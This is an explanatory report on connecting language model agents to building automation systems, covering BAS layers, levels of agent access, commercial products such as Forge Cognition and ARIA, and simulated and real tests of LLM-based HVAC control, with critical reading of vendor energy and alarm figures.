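# Safety design for language model agents in building automation systems

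## What is a building automation system, and where does a language model agent connect to it?

A building automation system (BAS), also called a building management system, is the set of sensors, controllers, network and server software that runs a building's equipment. It mostly controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts HVAC at roughly 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide, which is why most attempts at smarter control start there.

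The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes building automation systems (BAS) as operational technology (OT). NIST's glossary entry *operational technology* defines OT as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment", plus the systems that manage such devices. OT systems detect a physical change or directly cause one. The entry's examples include building management systems, fire control systems and physical access control mechanisms, so the software that controls a thermostat, a smoke damper or a door lock counts as OT. The newer definition in NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* omits fire control from its examples, but the guide still lists fire among the systems that a BAS may control.

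Companies and researchers are now connecting language models to this equipment. How much a model's mistake matters depends mostly on which part of the BAS the model connects to and whether it can write there or only read.

### The layers of a BAS

A European and international standard divides a BAS into three levels, which are easier to explain from the bottom up (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022, *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems*).

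The field level holds the sensors, which measure things like temperature, pressure and carbon dioxide, and the actuators, the motors that turn valves and dampers (adjustable flaps in an air duct). Above it, the automation level holds the controllers, small computers that each typically run one piece of equipment. The management level, at the top, holds the supervisory server and the operators' workstations. According to *Smart Buildings as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), staff configure target values, rules and schedules at the management level, and controllers at the automation level run the control loops that meet them.

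Many buildings now have a fourth, top layer of remote access and cloud services. Li and colleagues point out that manufacturers originally built automation systems as closed environments, but access over a building's intranet or the internet has become common.

The devices exchange values over a protocol, very often BACnet, whose designers did not make security a main requirement. Each value that can be read or written is called a point. Examples are the air temperature in a room, the position command to a damper and the on/off status of a fan. A setpoint is a point that holds a target, such as 21 °C. *Quiver* (2016), a paper on control experiments in a working university building, describes points that hold a decimal number, a two-way switch setting or one of several states. A BAS records thousands of points, and Neubauer and colleagues complain that the names are cryptic and differ from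 vendor to vendor. Anyone who wants to change the temperature in a particular room must first work out which point controls it.

### One reading up, one command down

Suppose that a single air-handling unit serves a floor of offices and a meeting room for 20 people. This layout resembles a real one at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, where a unit supplies six classrooms and an office area. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses that unit as its reference.

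Air returning from the rooms mixes with outdoor air, and three dampers set how much air the unit expels, admits and recirculates. The supply fan pulls the mixture through a filter and over a heating coil and a cooling coil, then pushes it into the ducts. Each room has a variable-air-volume (VAV) box, which is essentially a damper with its own controller. Every room receives air at the same temperature, and the box varies only the amount.

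In the example, the unit supplies air at 13 °C and the meeting room has a setpoint of 21 °C. (Real rooms often have separate setpoints for heating and cooling, with a band between them where the system spends energy on neither.)

Twenty people sit down and the room warms to 22 °C. The sensor sends that reading to the VAV box's controller, which subtracts the setpoint, gets an error of one degree and opens the damper further. Most such controllers use proportional–integral (PI) control, in which the output depends on both the current error and the error accumulated over time, so a small, persistent error keeps pushing the damper open. The controller repeats this process continually without needing another computer.

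If the damper is almost fully open and too little air still arrives, the box can send a request to the air-handling unit's controller. ASHRAE (2024), the American engineering society that writes the standard control sequences for these systems, describes requests as the way rooms signal a need to the central equipment. In Berkeley Lab's *MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints*, a software version of ASHRAE's Guideline 36, the controller counts the requests every 120 seconds. By default, it lowers the duct pressure setpoint by 12 pascals at each step. It ignores the first two requests, so a lone request has no effect, but each further request raises the setpoint by 15 pascals, up to a maximum of 32 per step.

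Meanwhile, the supervisory server collects the same 22 °C reading, stores it, displays it to the operator and perhaps forwards it to a cloud service. An agent will normally read one of these copies, which may be a minute old, and it can't tell from the copy whether the sensor is accurate.

To save chilled water, an operator raises the supply-air setpoint from 13 °C to 16 °C. The server writes the new value to a point in the unit's controller, where another PI loop closes the cooling valve partway until the air leaving the unit measures 16 °C. The command does not set room temperatures directly, and the rooms respond to the change in supply air after a delay.

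The heat the air removes is proportional to the airflow times the difference between room and supply temperature. That difference has shrunk from 8 degrees to 5, so each room needs 1.6 times as much air as before. An office whose box was running at 40% of its maximum flow goes to 64% and stays at 21 °C. The full meeting room was already at 80% and would now need 128%, so its box opens completely and the room warms to about 22.4 °C (ignoring humidity and heat through the walls). Every device has worked correctly, and the command was within normal limits. The fan also uses more electricity, which is why the library documentation in OpenModelica's *SupplyTemperature* advises against a supply-air setpoint above 18 °C in most cases.

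The outdoor-air damper involves a similar trade-off. When the air is 30 °C outside and 22 °C returning from the rooms, a mixture with one quarter outdoor air reaches the cooling coil at 24 °C, and an even mixture reaches it at 26 °C, so closing the damper saves energy. But it also lets carbon dioxide build up, soonest in the crowded meeting room, while a nearly empty office on the same unit may still have more fresh air than it needs.

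### Fast loops and supervisory control

The PI loops in the example hold targets set by supervisory control, which adjusts setpoints, schedules and operating modes every few minutes or hours. A schedule might put the building in occupied mode from 7:00 to 22:00 with a heating setpoint of 21 °C, and lower the setpoint to about 16 °C overnight.

Language models are too slow for the fastest HVAC control loops but fast enough for supervisory decisions, since a room's temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly. According to Neubauer and colleagues, these loops run on timescales from seconds for a fast damper to several minutes for switching between chillers. Their survey describes a language model system for controlling chillers that took about two seconds per decision. Designs with several steps of reasoning can take minutes.

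This arrangement provides some safety because the local controllers keep holding the last setpoint if the model stops responding. However, they will also keep holding it if it is a bad setpoint.

### Fire alarms, doors and lifts

Fire alarm, access control and lifts are usually separate systems with their own controllers and only limited links to the BAS, so an agent connected to the BAS does not automatically reach them. At a door, for example, a reader passes the badge data to a door controller, an access control server approves or refuses it, and a control panel releases the lock. The BAS might receive only a signal that somebody has entered the floor. It might receive a fault status from the lifts. The fire alarm panel typically has an interlock, in this case a wired connection that stops the air-handling unit's fan whatever the BAS commands.

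Access control and fire alarms are not always separate from the rest of the BAS. NIST's quick-start material for building owners lists both among the operations that these systems manage, and Li and colleagues describe both as increasingly integrated with the rest of the BAS. Integration makes it easier to share data between systems, but it also removes the physical isolation between them. Whether a command can pass from the ventilation system to the doors depends on the actual wiring and network, so it has to be checked in each building.

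### Models, agents and tool calls

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers. On its own, the model only produces text and has no connection to building equipment such as dampers.

A language model agent connects to a building automation system through tool calls. Developers give the model a list of functions it may use, such as one that reads a point and one that writes a point. When the model outputs a function's name and the details it needs, such as the point and the value to write, ordinary software recognises the call, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reads information, decides on a step, acts through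 a tool and uses the result to decide on the next step.

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, built a compact version for a simulated four-room system much like the example. Every five minutes, their software wrote the temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, weather and previous command into a text prompt. The model returned seven values, one for each of the four room dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan. A separate program checked that each value was present and within bounds before the simulator applied it. This check matters because, as they note, training on general text does not guarantee that a model understands a particular building, stays within its actuators' limits or predicts what a command will do.

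### Four kinds of connection

People use the phrase "AI in the building management system" for very different arrangements, so it helps to sort them by what the agent is technically able to do.

1. Reading data only. The agent receives copies of points and can explain why the meeting room is warm. It has no means of changing anything. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, language models typically work at this distance, on business networks, possibly with data exported from the OT network. A wrong answer can send a technician to the wrong room.
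2. Recommending to an operator. The agent proposes lowering the supply air to 14 °C, and a person decides whether to enter the change. The protection is as good as that person's attention and knowledge of the plant.
3. Writing setpoints. The agent's tool call changes the value itself, and the existing local loops carry it out. Some experiments go a step lower and let the model command dampers and valves directly, as Shioda and colleagues did in simulation.
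4. Writing control programs or configuration. The agent alters the logic inside a controller: how it counts requests, say, or the highest supply-air setpoint it will accept. The altered logic keeps running after the agent has disconnected, and it may no longer contain the limit that would have caught a bad setpoint.

Neubauer and colleagues use a different scale with four levels of responsibility: the model advises, drafts something for a person to review, commands alone where little is at stake, or commands alone where safety is at stake. A building owner has to choose both the agent's technical access, described in the list above, and its authority to make decisions. On their scale, a new comfort temperature is a low-stakes command and a change to emergency ventilation is one with safety at stake, but both can be the same tool call, with one point and one value. An agent that drafts a control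 program for an engineer to check and load has less authority than one that writes setpoints unsupervised.

### Why this differs from office software

An agent's mistakes in a building can be harder to undo than its mistakes in office software, where someone can restore a damaged spreadsheet from yesterday's copy. If an agent shuts off ventilation to a meeting room, restoring the old setpoint doesn't undo the hour that 20 people have already spent there without fresh air.

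According to NIST's guide, the main concern in ordinary information technology is the confidentiality and integrity of data, and some downtime is tolerable. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the physical process second, and even a brief interruption may be unacceptable, so operators may not be able to fix a problem by rebooting. They often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and they need to test a software change thoroughly before they install it. These requirements are probably too strict for a comfort system in an ordinary office block, where a few minutes without cooling harms nobody, though the same few minutes can matter a great deal in a server room or a hospital.

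The age of the equipment widens the gap. NIST gives typical office computing components a life of three to five years, against 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer for operational technology (OT). The buildings are often decades old, and owners have refitted them repeatedly without keeping good records. An agent installed in 2026 may well send commands to a 2011 controller that has no spare memory or processing power for added security features.

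## What are language model agents doing in buildings today?

Most language model agents sold for buildings read data and advise people. They answer operators' questions, sort alarms, look for the causes of faults and suggest cheaper settings. At least one can also write setpoints when a user asks it to. Software that adjusts equipment all day without asking anyone is often an older kind of optimiser, which predicts a building's needs from past data and calculates settings without a language model. Sellers market both as "AI", so people can easily mistake an optimiser's energy savings for evidence about an agent.

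### Answering questions and making forecasts

The simplest product is a chat interface to the building's data. An operator asks about a chiller, and the model finds the right points, draws a chart and perhaps suggests what is wrong.

The Hong Kong government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department manages over 8,000 buildings. *Enhancing Building Services Management System with AI and Semantic Model* (Hou, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes a "knowledge library" that department staff can question in ordinary language. The developers took an open-source language model and trained it further on questions and answers about the department's equipment. They labelled that equipment with Brick, a standard vocabulary for what each device is, where it is and what it belongs to, which avoids the problem of cryptic point names.

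Four agents divide the work. One picks out keywords from the user's request, and the others fetch data, plot graphs and forecast the cooling load, the amount of heat the chillers will have to remove. The forecast comes from XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method. Engineers then decide which chillers to run, and the agents send no commands.

The department tried this in one office building with 1,565 sensors. The forecasting model the agents supplied accounted for 82% of the variation in cooling load, against 89% for a model built by people, but took days instead of months to set up. The published error figures are less reliable because, for both models, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error. This is mathematically impossible for a single set of errors, so at least one number or label must be wrong. Hou and colleagues also measured their own system and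 report no energy saving from it.

### Sorting alarms at Nvidia's headquarters

In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies, which makes controls for buildings and industry, launched Forge Cognition, a platform that uses technology from Nvidia and Dell. It adds AI agents and digital twins (software replicas of equipment, for trying out changes) to the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. The fullest account is *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026), for which Lichtenberg interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu.

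Forge Cognition has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Honeywell has not yet switched on the autonomous one, Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg. He expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which each customer will decide when to switch to it. He also said he wouldn't deploy the agents without Honeywell's conventional control system in place.

Honeywell's launch announcement describes agents that "autonomously coordinate actions" across existing systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that operators set the level of oversight and can override the platform at any time. But the announcement does not specify which commands an agent may send in semi-autonomous mode, which a buyer would need to know before connecting anything.

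The trial began with a challenge. In January 2026 Nvidia's leaders asked which real building would prove the idea, and Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, proposed one of Nvidia's own. The companies chose Voyager, a headquarters building of about 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres) in Santa Clara, and gave themselves 90 days to show results. They agreed on five performance targets, measured the starting position and tracked progress weekly across about 900 pieces of equipment. (A Honeywell data director gave a much larger number in Control Global's *Honeywell’s AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* (2026), where he spoke of connecting 100,000 "assets" for Nvidia. He may have been counting individual data points, or more than one building.)

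Alarms were the first target. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that roughly 90% to 95% of alarms in Voyager's security and access control system were false. Nvidia needed eight or nine people on each shift to clear them. Honeywell trained Nemotron, Nvidia's open language model, on the company's engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from noise. Operators can open each alarm the agent has classified and mark whether they agree.

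Honeywell reports a reduction of up to 90% in unnecessary alerts related to the building management system. The 90% to 95% figure is the share of security alarms that were false to begin with, so the two figures together do not show that the agent removed 90% of false security alarms.

The 90% figure also leaves out how many real alarms the agent dismissed, which matters most for safety. Suppose a building produces 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real. An agent that filters out 90% of the false alarms leaves the operator with 95 false alarms and all 50 real ones. An agent that also dismissed ten of the real alarms would score the same 90%. The operators' reviews could reveal such misses, but only if they include the alarms the agent dismissed.

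The agents' second target was energy. They broke the utility bill down by floor, zone and time of day and flagged that many zones, according to Venkatarayalu, were heated to a standard of about 58 °F (14 °C) all year, with no adjustment for warmer weather. Honeywell and Nvidia identified potential savings of close to 10% but have not yet achieved them.

Honeywell's launch release, which e-works (2026) reposted as *霍尼韦尔科技携手英伟达、戴尔科技推出Forge Cognition*, also reports a comfort score above 95%. Honeywell calculates this score from temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide readings, not from asking occupants, and gives no score from before the trial. All of the Voyager results come from Honeywell, which sells the system, and Nvidia, the customer, also has an interest because it supplies the models and chips. Honeywell is also running pilots at a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt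 University and two of its own campuses, but the release gives results only for Voyager.

### Which software sends the commands?

BrainBox AI, a Montreal business now owned by the HVAC manufacturer Trane Technologies, sells both an optimiser and a language model agent, which Trane Technologies lists under separate headings. The optimiser, AI Control, uses deep learning to predict what a building will need and sends "live equipment commands". The agent, ARIA, uses language models for what the company calls "human-in-the-loop automated actions".

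Trane writes in *Elevate Your Building Operations with Smart Building Artificial Intelligence* that AI Control works "without human intervention". BrainBox AI describes a cycle that runs every minute for the water side of the plant and every five minutes for the air side. In each cycle, the software reads the data, calculates commands and passes them to a separate safety service. If an alarm occurs, the optimiser stops and the building returns to its default settings.

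The optimiser's commands normally enter the building at priority 9. BACnet ranks competing commands to a point in a priority array of 16 slots, where 1 is the highest priority. A manual override uses priority 8, so if a technician has overridden a fan to work on it, the optimiser's command has no effect.

BrainBox gave ARIA a more modest job from the start. Its co-founder Jean-Simon Venne explained in *BrainBox Figured Out How to Eliminate Hallucinations in Its Gen AI* (2024) that a building engineer would stop using the product after a single hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The models behind ARIA include Anthropic's Claude, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Customers have to install the optimiser before ARIA, so a building with ARIA normally has both.

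The vendors' descriptions of ARIA differ on whether it can write to equipment. BrainBox AI's *ARIA* says customers can assign it simple tasks such as adjusting HVAC schedules and setpoints. The parent company's product page, Trane's *Smarter Building Insights with AI*, mentions only diagnosis, access to data and recommendations. The two companies may offer different configurations. Neither source explains whether ARIA asks for confirmation before it writes a value or treats the user's request as sufficient approval. This matters because a user who types "make the third floor cooler" has approved a goal, but the model still has to choose which point to change and what value to write.

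R-Zero, an American company, divides the work in a similar way. Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reports that its software connects to an existing building management system through a gateway, ranks sources of waste by cost, recommends corrections and measures the results. A separate function can automatically adjust ventilation to the number of people using a space. R-Zero calls all of this "physical AI" and does not specify whether a language model does any of it.

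The US Department of War plans to go further with a "Virtual BAS Operator" that detects faults and corrects them by itself over the existing BACnet network. Its research programme SERDP-ESTCP is funding a field trial, due to finish in 2028. Developers will adapt the model to each site using one month of data, and a safety layer will check every action against that site's limits. One criterion for success is that the software carries out nearly all routine commands automatically. Confusingly, the project is also called Project ARIA, but the department names no supplier and does not say whether the operator is a language model.

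### Work orders and controller programs

CUBE USA sells an agent for commissioning, which means starting up a new control system and checking that it works as designed. According to the company's article *CUBE Bot AI Agent*, the agent finds devices that don't communicate, checks that each sensor and valve matches its point, loads the program database into every controller and runs functional tests. After handover, it monitors for faults and can create work orders for technicians.

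Loading controller programs gives an agent deeper access than writing setpoints does, but the company doesn't describe an approval step before a program is loaded. Instead, it emphasizes that the agent acts without step-by-step commands. The company says the product is in use on real projects and has cut commissioning times by more than half, but it names no project and gives no measurements. It also doesn't specify what kind of AI the agent uses.

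Many buildings run with manual overrides that somebody set and forgot, and CUBE Bot is advertised as a tool that "detects and corrects them". Correcting a forgotten override saves energy, but this function needs particular care because a technician may have set the override an hour ago to keep a fan off during a repair. The agent would need a reliable way to tell the difference. BrainBox's optimiser normally writes at a lower priority than the override, which typically avoids the problem.

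| System | What makes the decisions | What it can change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong knowledge library | Language model agents, with XGBoost for forecasts | Nothing | Engineers act on the forecasts |
| Forge Cognition | Agents that use Nemotron language models, with simulations | Connected systems, but the autonomous mode is off | Operators |
| ARIA (BrainBox AI, Trane) | Language models, including Claude | Schedules and setpoints, according to BrainBox | The user who makes the request; any further step is unclear |
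| AI Control (BrainBox AI, Trane) | Deep-learning optimiser | HVAC equipment commands | Nobody for each command; a manual override wins |
| R-Zero | AI of an unspecified type | Ventilation | Nobody for each ventilation change; staff act on other advice |
| CUBE Bot | AI of an unspecified type | Controller programs and overrides | Unspecified |
| Project ARIA (Department of War) | AI of an unspecified type | HVAC settings | A software safety layer, for routine commands |

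### How much energy do these systems save?

The largest reported savings come from sellers, and most are for optimisers. Trane Technologies reports that AI Control saves the retailer Dollar Tree almost 8 million kilowatt-hours and over $1 million a year across 600 stores, or roughly 13,000 kilowatt-hours and $1,700 per store. It also reports a 42.7% cut in HVAC energy in four months at Meera Tower, a 52-storey residential building in Dubai. The building's cooling needs change with the season, so a four-month result depends heavily on what Trane compared it with.

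A better-designed test at Loyola University in Chicago found a smaller saving. PHCPPros' *BrainBox AI Automated Emissions Reduction Success in Loyola University Building in Chicago* describes a year-long randomised trial of BrainBox's software that compared three modes of control. BrainBox AI's *Leveraging AI and AER for Sustainable Excellence* reports a saving of 10% of HVAC energy. The building was already efficient, which left less to save. If HVAC takes about 38% of the building's energy, the worldwide average, the saving is only about 4% of its total energy use.

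At least one product of this type, a cloud-based optimiser, has been tested independently. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, had a national laboratory test it in the field, and GSA (2022) reports savings of 5% to 11% of whole-building energy. This is a good result, equal to roughly 13% to 29% of HVAC energy if the savings all came from HVAC. In a later test of supervisory control with machine learning, GSA also encountered known difficulties in deploying such systems.

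R-Zero's figures need the same care as Honeywell's 10%. The company found $77,000 in "savings opportunities" in a New York office tower of about 650,000 square feet, or about 12 cents per square foot, but the tower may not have saved any of that money yet. In hospital administrative areas, R-Zero reports cutting HVAC energy use by about 30% within 60 days. Turning down HVAC in empty rooms doesn't require a language model, though, and the monitored zones there were empty enough to go into standby about two-thirds of the time.

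None of these numbers isolates what a language model contributes. AWS advertises energy savings of up to 25% for ARIA combined with the optimiser, and the optimiser may well account for all of those savings. The case for the agents themselves rests more on the time they save staff, and the evidence for that is mostly Honeywell's alarm figure and the reported reduction from months to days in Hong Kong.

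### Why owners adopt them

Sellers put energy cost first among the reasons to use agents. Trane and CUBE both cite the US Department of Energy for a figure of up to 30% waste, but Trane applies it to all the energy that commercial buildings buy, while CUBE blames the whole 30% on badly run building management systems. Trane's version seems safer to rely on, since some waste presumably comes from causes such as poor insulation, which no agent can fix by changing a setpoint.

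Staff shortages may be the stronger motive. Noda, another supplier, launched its agents in July 2026 to ease a shortage of building engineers as well as to cut costs, according to *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026). The Department of War describes automation systems that nobody attends. In *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Kapur says that large facilities already run themselves "maybe 95%" of the time, but that after 50 years of added software and equipment, the people who handle the exceptions can no longer keep up.

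This motive is hard to reconcile with requiring human approval. Recommended setpoints are of little use in a building with nobody to enter them, so the owners with the fewest staff have the most reason to want an agent that writes setpoints itself, but they also have the fewest people to notice its mistakes. Kapur himself expects Honeywell to build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous", which suits customers who still have operators.

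Alarm overload is the third reason, and handling it can take as many staff as Voyager's eight or nine people per shift. Honeywell plans to unveil a security product in early 2027 that ranks alarms and writes reports in ordinary language, according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026). Around the same time, it expects to unveil Niagara 5, a new version of a widely used framework for connecting building equipment from different makers. Niagara 5 will link HVAC with fire, security and access control, and Honeywell intends to combine it with Forge Cognition. An agent could then use fire and door data as well as temperatures, and owners would have to decide separately whether it may send commands to the fire and door systems.

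## How well do language models control heating and cooling when tested?

In simulated buildings, the strongest language models tested control heating and cooling about as well as good conventional methods, and sometimes use less energy. Weaker models can do worse than ordinary rule-based control. Tests in real buildings are rare, and the best-known one reported a saving of 47.9% compared with a thermostat fixed at 23 °C.

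Researchers usually compare language models with three older methods. Rule-based control follows instructions an engineer set in advance, such as a schedule or the request-counting rules in ASHRAE's Guideline 36. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the building to forecast the next few hours, calculates the best series of commands, applies the first one and recalculates. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries commands, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn the best score for comfort and energy.

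### What 66 studies add up to

The most complete count of the evidence is a September 2026 review by Neubauer and colleagues. They searched one database for peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to March 2026, found 142 and kept 66. Only 15 of the 66 are about control, while almost half are about building energy models, where an engineer can catch a mistake before it affects the building.

One reviewer sorted the studies by how ready their systems were for use, and rated none as ready now, three as near-term and 63 as research-only. To count as ready now, a system needed sustained or repeated use in a real building, under human oversight and without independent authority over safety-critical actions. A near-term system had shown that it could do its intended job but still needed, for example, further field tests or a lower cost. All other systems were rated research-only.

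A test in a live building did not guarantee that a system would be classed as near-term. A chat interface to a building's sensors had a live pilot but was classed as research-only because its model couldn't take in enough text at once for everyday use. A tool for extracting information from building documents was classed as near-term without a live pilot because its job was limited, people supervised it and its developers had tested it on records from 13 real buildings.

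Two of the three near-term papers describe the same office trial. The third describes the document tool, which some of the review's authors helped develop, as they disclose. The near-term evidence for controlling equipment therefore comes from a single office.

The tests of control are also the least realistic. Of the 15 control papers, 12 used only simulation, two report the office trial, and one used past data from a commercial building. Of all 66 studies, four describe pilots and none describes sustained operation.

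These figures lag behind the models now on sale. The studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o most often, and the review leaves out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, where new agent designs often appear first. It may also miss unpublished failures. No second reviewer checked the classifications, although Neubauer and colleagues released them for others to reassess. Newer models may well perform much better, but they would still need a long trial in a real building to meet the review's standard for being ready now.

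### The office trial in Yokohama

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes the office trial, which took place in Japan in early 2024. GPT-4 chose the temperature settings in a rented office of 322 square metres, with seven HVAC units and an average of about 19 people present a day. Two of the five authors, Sawada and Mizuno, work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes HVAC equipment.

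Every two hours during the working day, the software put together a text prompt. It listed the temperature around each unit, the unit's current setpoint and estimated power use, the outdoor temperature and the strength of the sunlight. It also included office workers' comfort ratings, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the model's earlier decisions, each paired with the conditions two hours later. In one version of the system, a second model that could read images also described a floor map showing warm areas, cool areas and where people were.

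GPT-4 then proposed a setpoint between 18 °C and 26 °C for each unit, or switched it off. It did this ten times, and the system used the most common answer. Human operators checked the settings for safety.

For comparison, the same units ran in automatic mode at a constant 23 °C, the office's standard winter setting. The version without the map used 47.9% less electricity than this baseline, and the version with the map used 35.0% less. Comfort ratings improved by about 26% with both versions. The more expensive version cost $3.62 a day to run.

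Much of the saving probably came from simple changes. On one day that Sawada and colleagues describe in detail, the model set a unit to 20 °C after a worker reported feeling slightly cold, then switched it off once the rating reached "comfortable". The trial did not compare the model with a 20 °C setpoint and a timer, which any owner could try without a language model.

The version without the map also sometimes switched off units while people were nearby. It had no information about anyone who hadn't sent a rating. The version with the map took those people into account, which may explain part of its smaller saving.

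The trial ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March. Neubauer and colleagues give its length as about 7.5 weeks, which seems to include the gap. The two periods contain 30 weekdays, divided among the baseline and the two versions of the system, so each had perhaps ten days. Sawada and colleagues estimate that each extra degree outdoors cut electricity use by about 6.4 kilowatt-hours, or 12% of the average day's consumption. A mild week could therefore change the result noticeably, but they still found a clear saving after adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people.

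A trial of this size can show that the sensors, model and equipment work together in an occupied office, and can detect a large energy saving. It can't show how the system would perform in summer, or in a building with a central air-handling unit. Because people checked the settings, it also can't show how safe the model would be on its own.

Rare errors are the hardest to rule out. If the model ran for 20 days and set seven units five times a day, it chose 700 settings. Even if all 700 had been safe, by a standard rule of thumb the true error rate could be as high as 3 in 700, or about one bad setting every seven working days.

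### Newer tests in simulation

In the most recent test, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (*ThermoLLM*, 2026) connected a 2026 OpenAI model, which they call GPT Sol-6, to a simulated single-storey office with five zones. Every 15 minutes, the model received current conditions, the last ten steps of history and a structured description of how the zones, sensors and equipment were connected. It planned heating and cooling setpoints for the next 75 minutes. The software applied only the first step of each plan, then the model planned again. If an answer was malformed or outside the permitted range, fixed rules took over.

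Bhatt and colleagues ran one-week tests in the climates of Chicago, New York and Arizona, in January and June. They compared ThermoLLM with four other controllers: fixed rules, RL, MPC with a building model learned from data, and DARLIN, an earlier language model system that looks up research papers for guidance. ThermoLLM came first in all six tests on a score that weighted energy and comfort equally.

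ThermoLLM's advantage in comfort depended on which controller it was compared with. In Chicago in January, conditions were outside the comfort range for 5% of the occupied samples under ThermoLLM, 20% under the MPC controller, 31% under the RL controller and 62% under the fixed rules, which were evidently a poor choice for that building in winter. In June, the fixed rules gave the best comfort in all three cities, beating ThermoLLM by one or two percentage points, but used the most energy.

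Another design gives the language model a smaller role. Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, simulated a house with a heat pump and trained four RL controllers to run it. Every five minutes, each controller proposed a command and the language model picked one or blended two, so even a poor choice came from commands the trained controllers had proposed.

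With GPT-4.1 choosing among the proposed actions, the system earned a 5.1% higher reward over ten simulated days than the best RL controller on its own. The reward combined comfort with electricity cost, so the result doesn't mean the system used 5.1% less energy. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than that RL controller. The prompt included the reward each proposed action would earn in the next step. A short program could pick the action with the highest reward, but the published results don't compare GPT-4.1 with such a program, so it's unclear how much GPT-4.1's judgement added.

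Demirel and colleagues also counted unusable answers from the two small models under 77 settings that control how random the output is. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B returned malformed output for 6.0% of requests, and the system fell back on an RL controller in 9.3% of steps, or about 27 times a day. At some moderate settings it produced no malformed output, yet the fallback still took over in about 8% of steps. Those answers were probably well formed but broke a rule, for example because the two weights didn't add up to one, so a count of formatting errors alone would have missed them. ThermoLLM had a much lower fallback rate of 0.07%, or about once every two weeks of operation.

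Neubauer and colleagues also review a test of a language model for controlling a hospital's chillers. The model saved 1.9% more energy than a policy written by experts. The original paper calls the test a field study, but according to the review, its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the hospital's plant. Differences between the simulation and the real plant could erase a gain that small.

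### How do they compare with conventional control?

The reported gains come from different buildings and use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The large saving comes from a comparison with the baseline that was easiest to beat.

| Test | Compared with | Result for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama office (real) | Constant 23 °C | 47.9% less electricity |
| Four-room system (simulated) | Rules based on Guideline 36 | 6.8–7.4% less electricity, but more time above the carbon dioxide limit |
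| Four-room system (simulated) | Trained RL controller | 2.5–3.0% less electricity, but worse ventilation |
| Heat pump (simulated) | Best single RL controller | 5.1% higher reward when GPT-4.1 chose among RL controllers |
| Hospital chillers (simulated) | Experts' policy | 1.9% more energy saved |

Shioda and colleagues ran the four-room tests. Their comparison is the most informative because it reports ventilation separately from energy. They ran GPT-5 three times through the same five summer days. In the run they report in most detail, GPT-5 brought in 7.8% less outdoor air than the rule-based controller. Carbon dioxide stayed within the limit of 1,000 parts per million for 95.0% of the occupied time, compared with 97.3% with the rule-based controller.

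The excess was small, so the saving made little difference to the occupants. Over the five days, the rooms were above the limit for a combined ten hours or so under GPT-5, by an average of only 5 parts per million, compared with about five and a half hours under the rules, by an average of 23.

GPT-5's instructions may explain some of this. In early runs, it kept carbon dioxide near 900 parts per million, so Shioda and colleagues added an upper limit of 1,050 to its prompt alongside the target of 1,000. The rule-based controller aimed for 950. A higher target lets the system bring in less outdoor air, which lowers the cost of cooling.

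The RL controller used 4.5% less electricity than the rule-based controller while improving both temperature control and ventilation, so it was arguably the best controller overall. However, it had been trained for 10,000 simulated days in the simulator used for the test, while GPT-5 had only a written description of the system. A real building would not match the RL controller's training so closely.

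gpt-oss-20b, an open model small enough to run on a building's own computer, performed worst. It used 5.6% more electricity than the rule-based controller and let carbon dioxide reach 1,201 parts per million. Further training with scores from the simulator didn't help. Owners who want to keep building data on site can't assume that a small model will match a large one.

Language models also did worse than the best conventional methods in older tests. Sawada and colleagues cite a simulation in which ChatGPT cut energy use by 16.8% and RL cut it by 24.1%, and another in which GPT-4 roughly matched RL but did worse than MPC. They also cite a two-month MPC trial in a real office that reduced HVAC energy by 40%, close to the Yokohama result. Today's language models are far more capable than these older ones, so the ranking may have changed, as ThermoLLM's results suggest. MPC and RL have also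 had relatively few tests in real buildings, as Neubauer and colleagues point out.

Language models have a stronger advantage in setup. MPC needs an accurate model of each building, and RL needs a simulator and a carefully chosen reward. Bhatt and colleagues trained a separate RL controller for each city and season, while ThermoLLM needed no training. For an old building with poor records, easier setup could matter more than a difference of a few percent in energy use, although someone still has to give the language model a correct description of the equipment.

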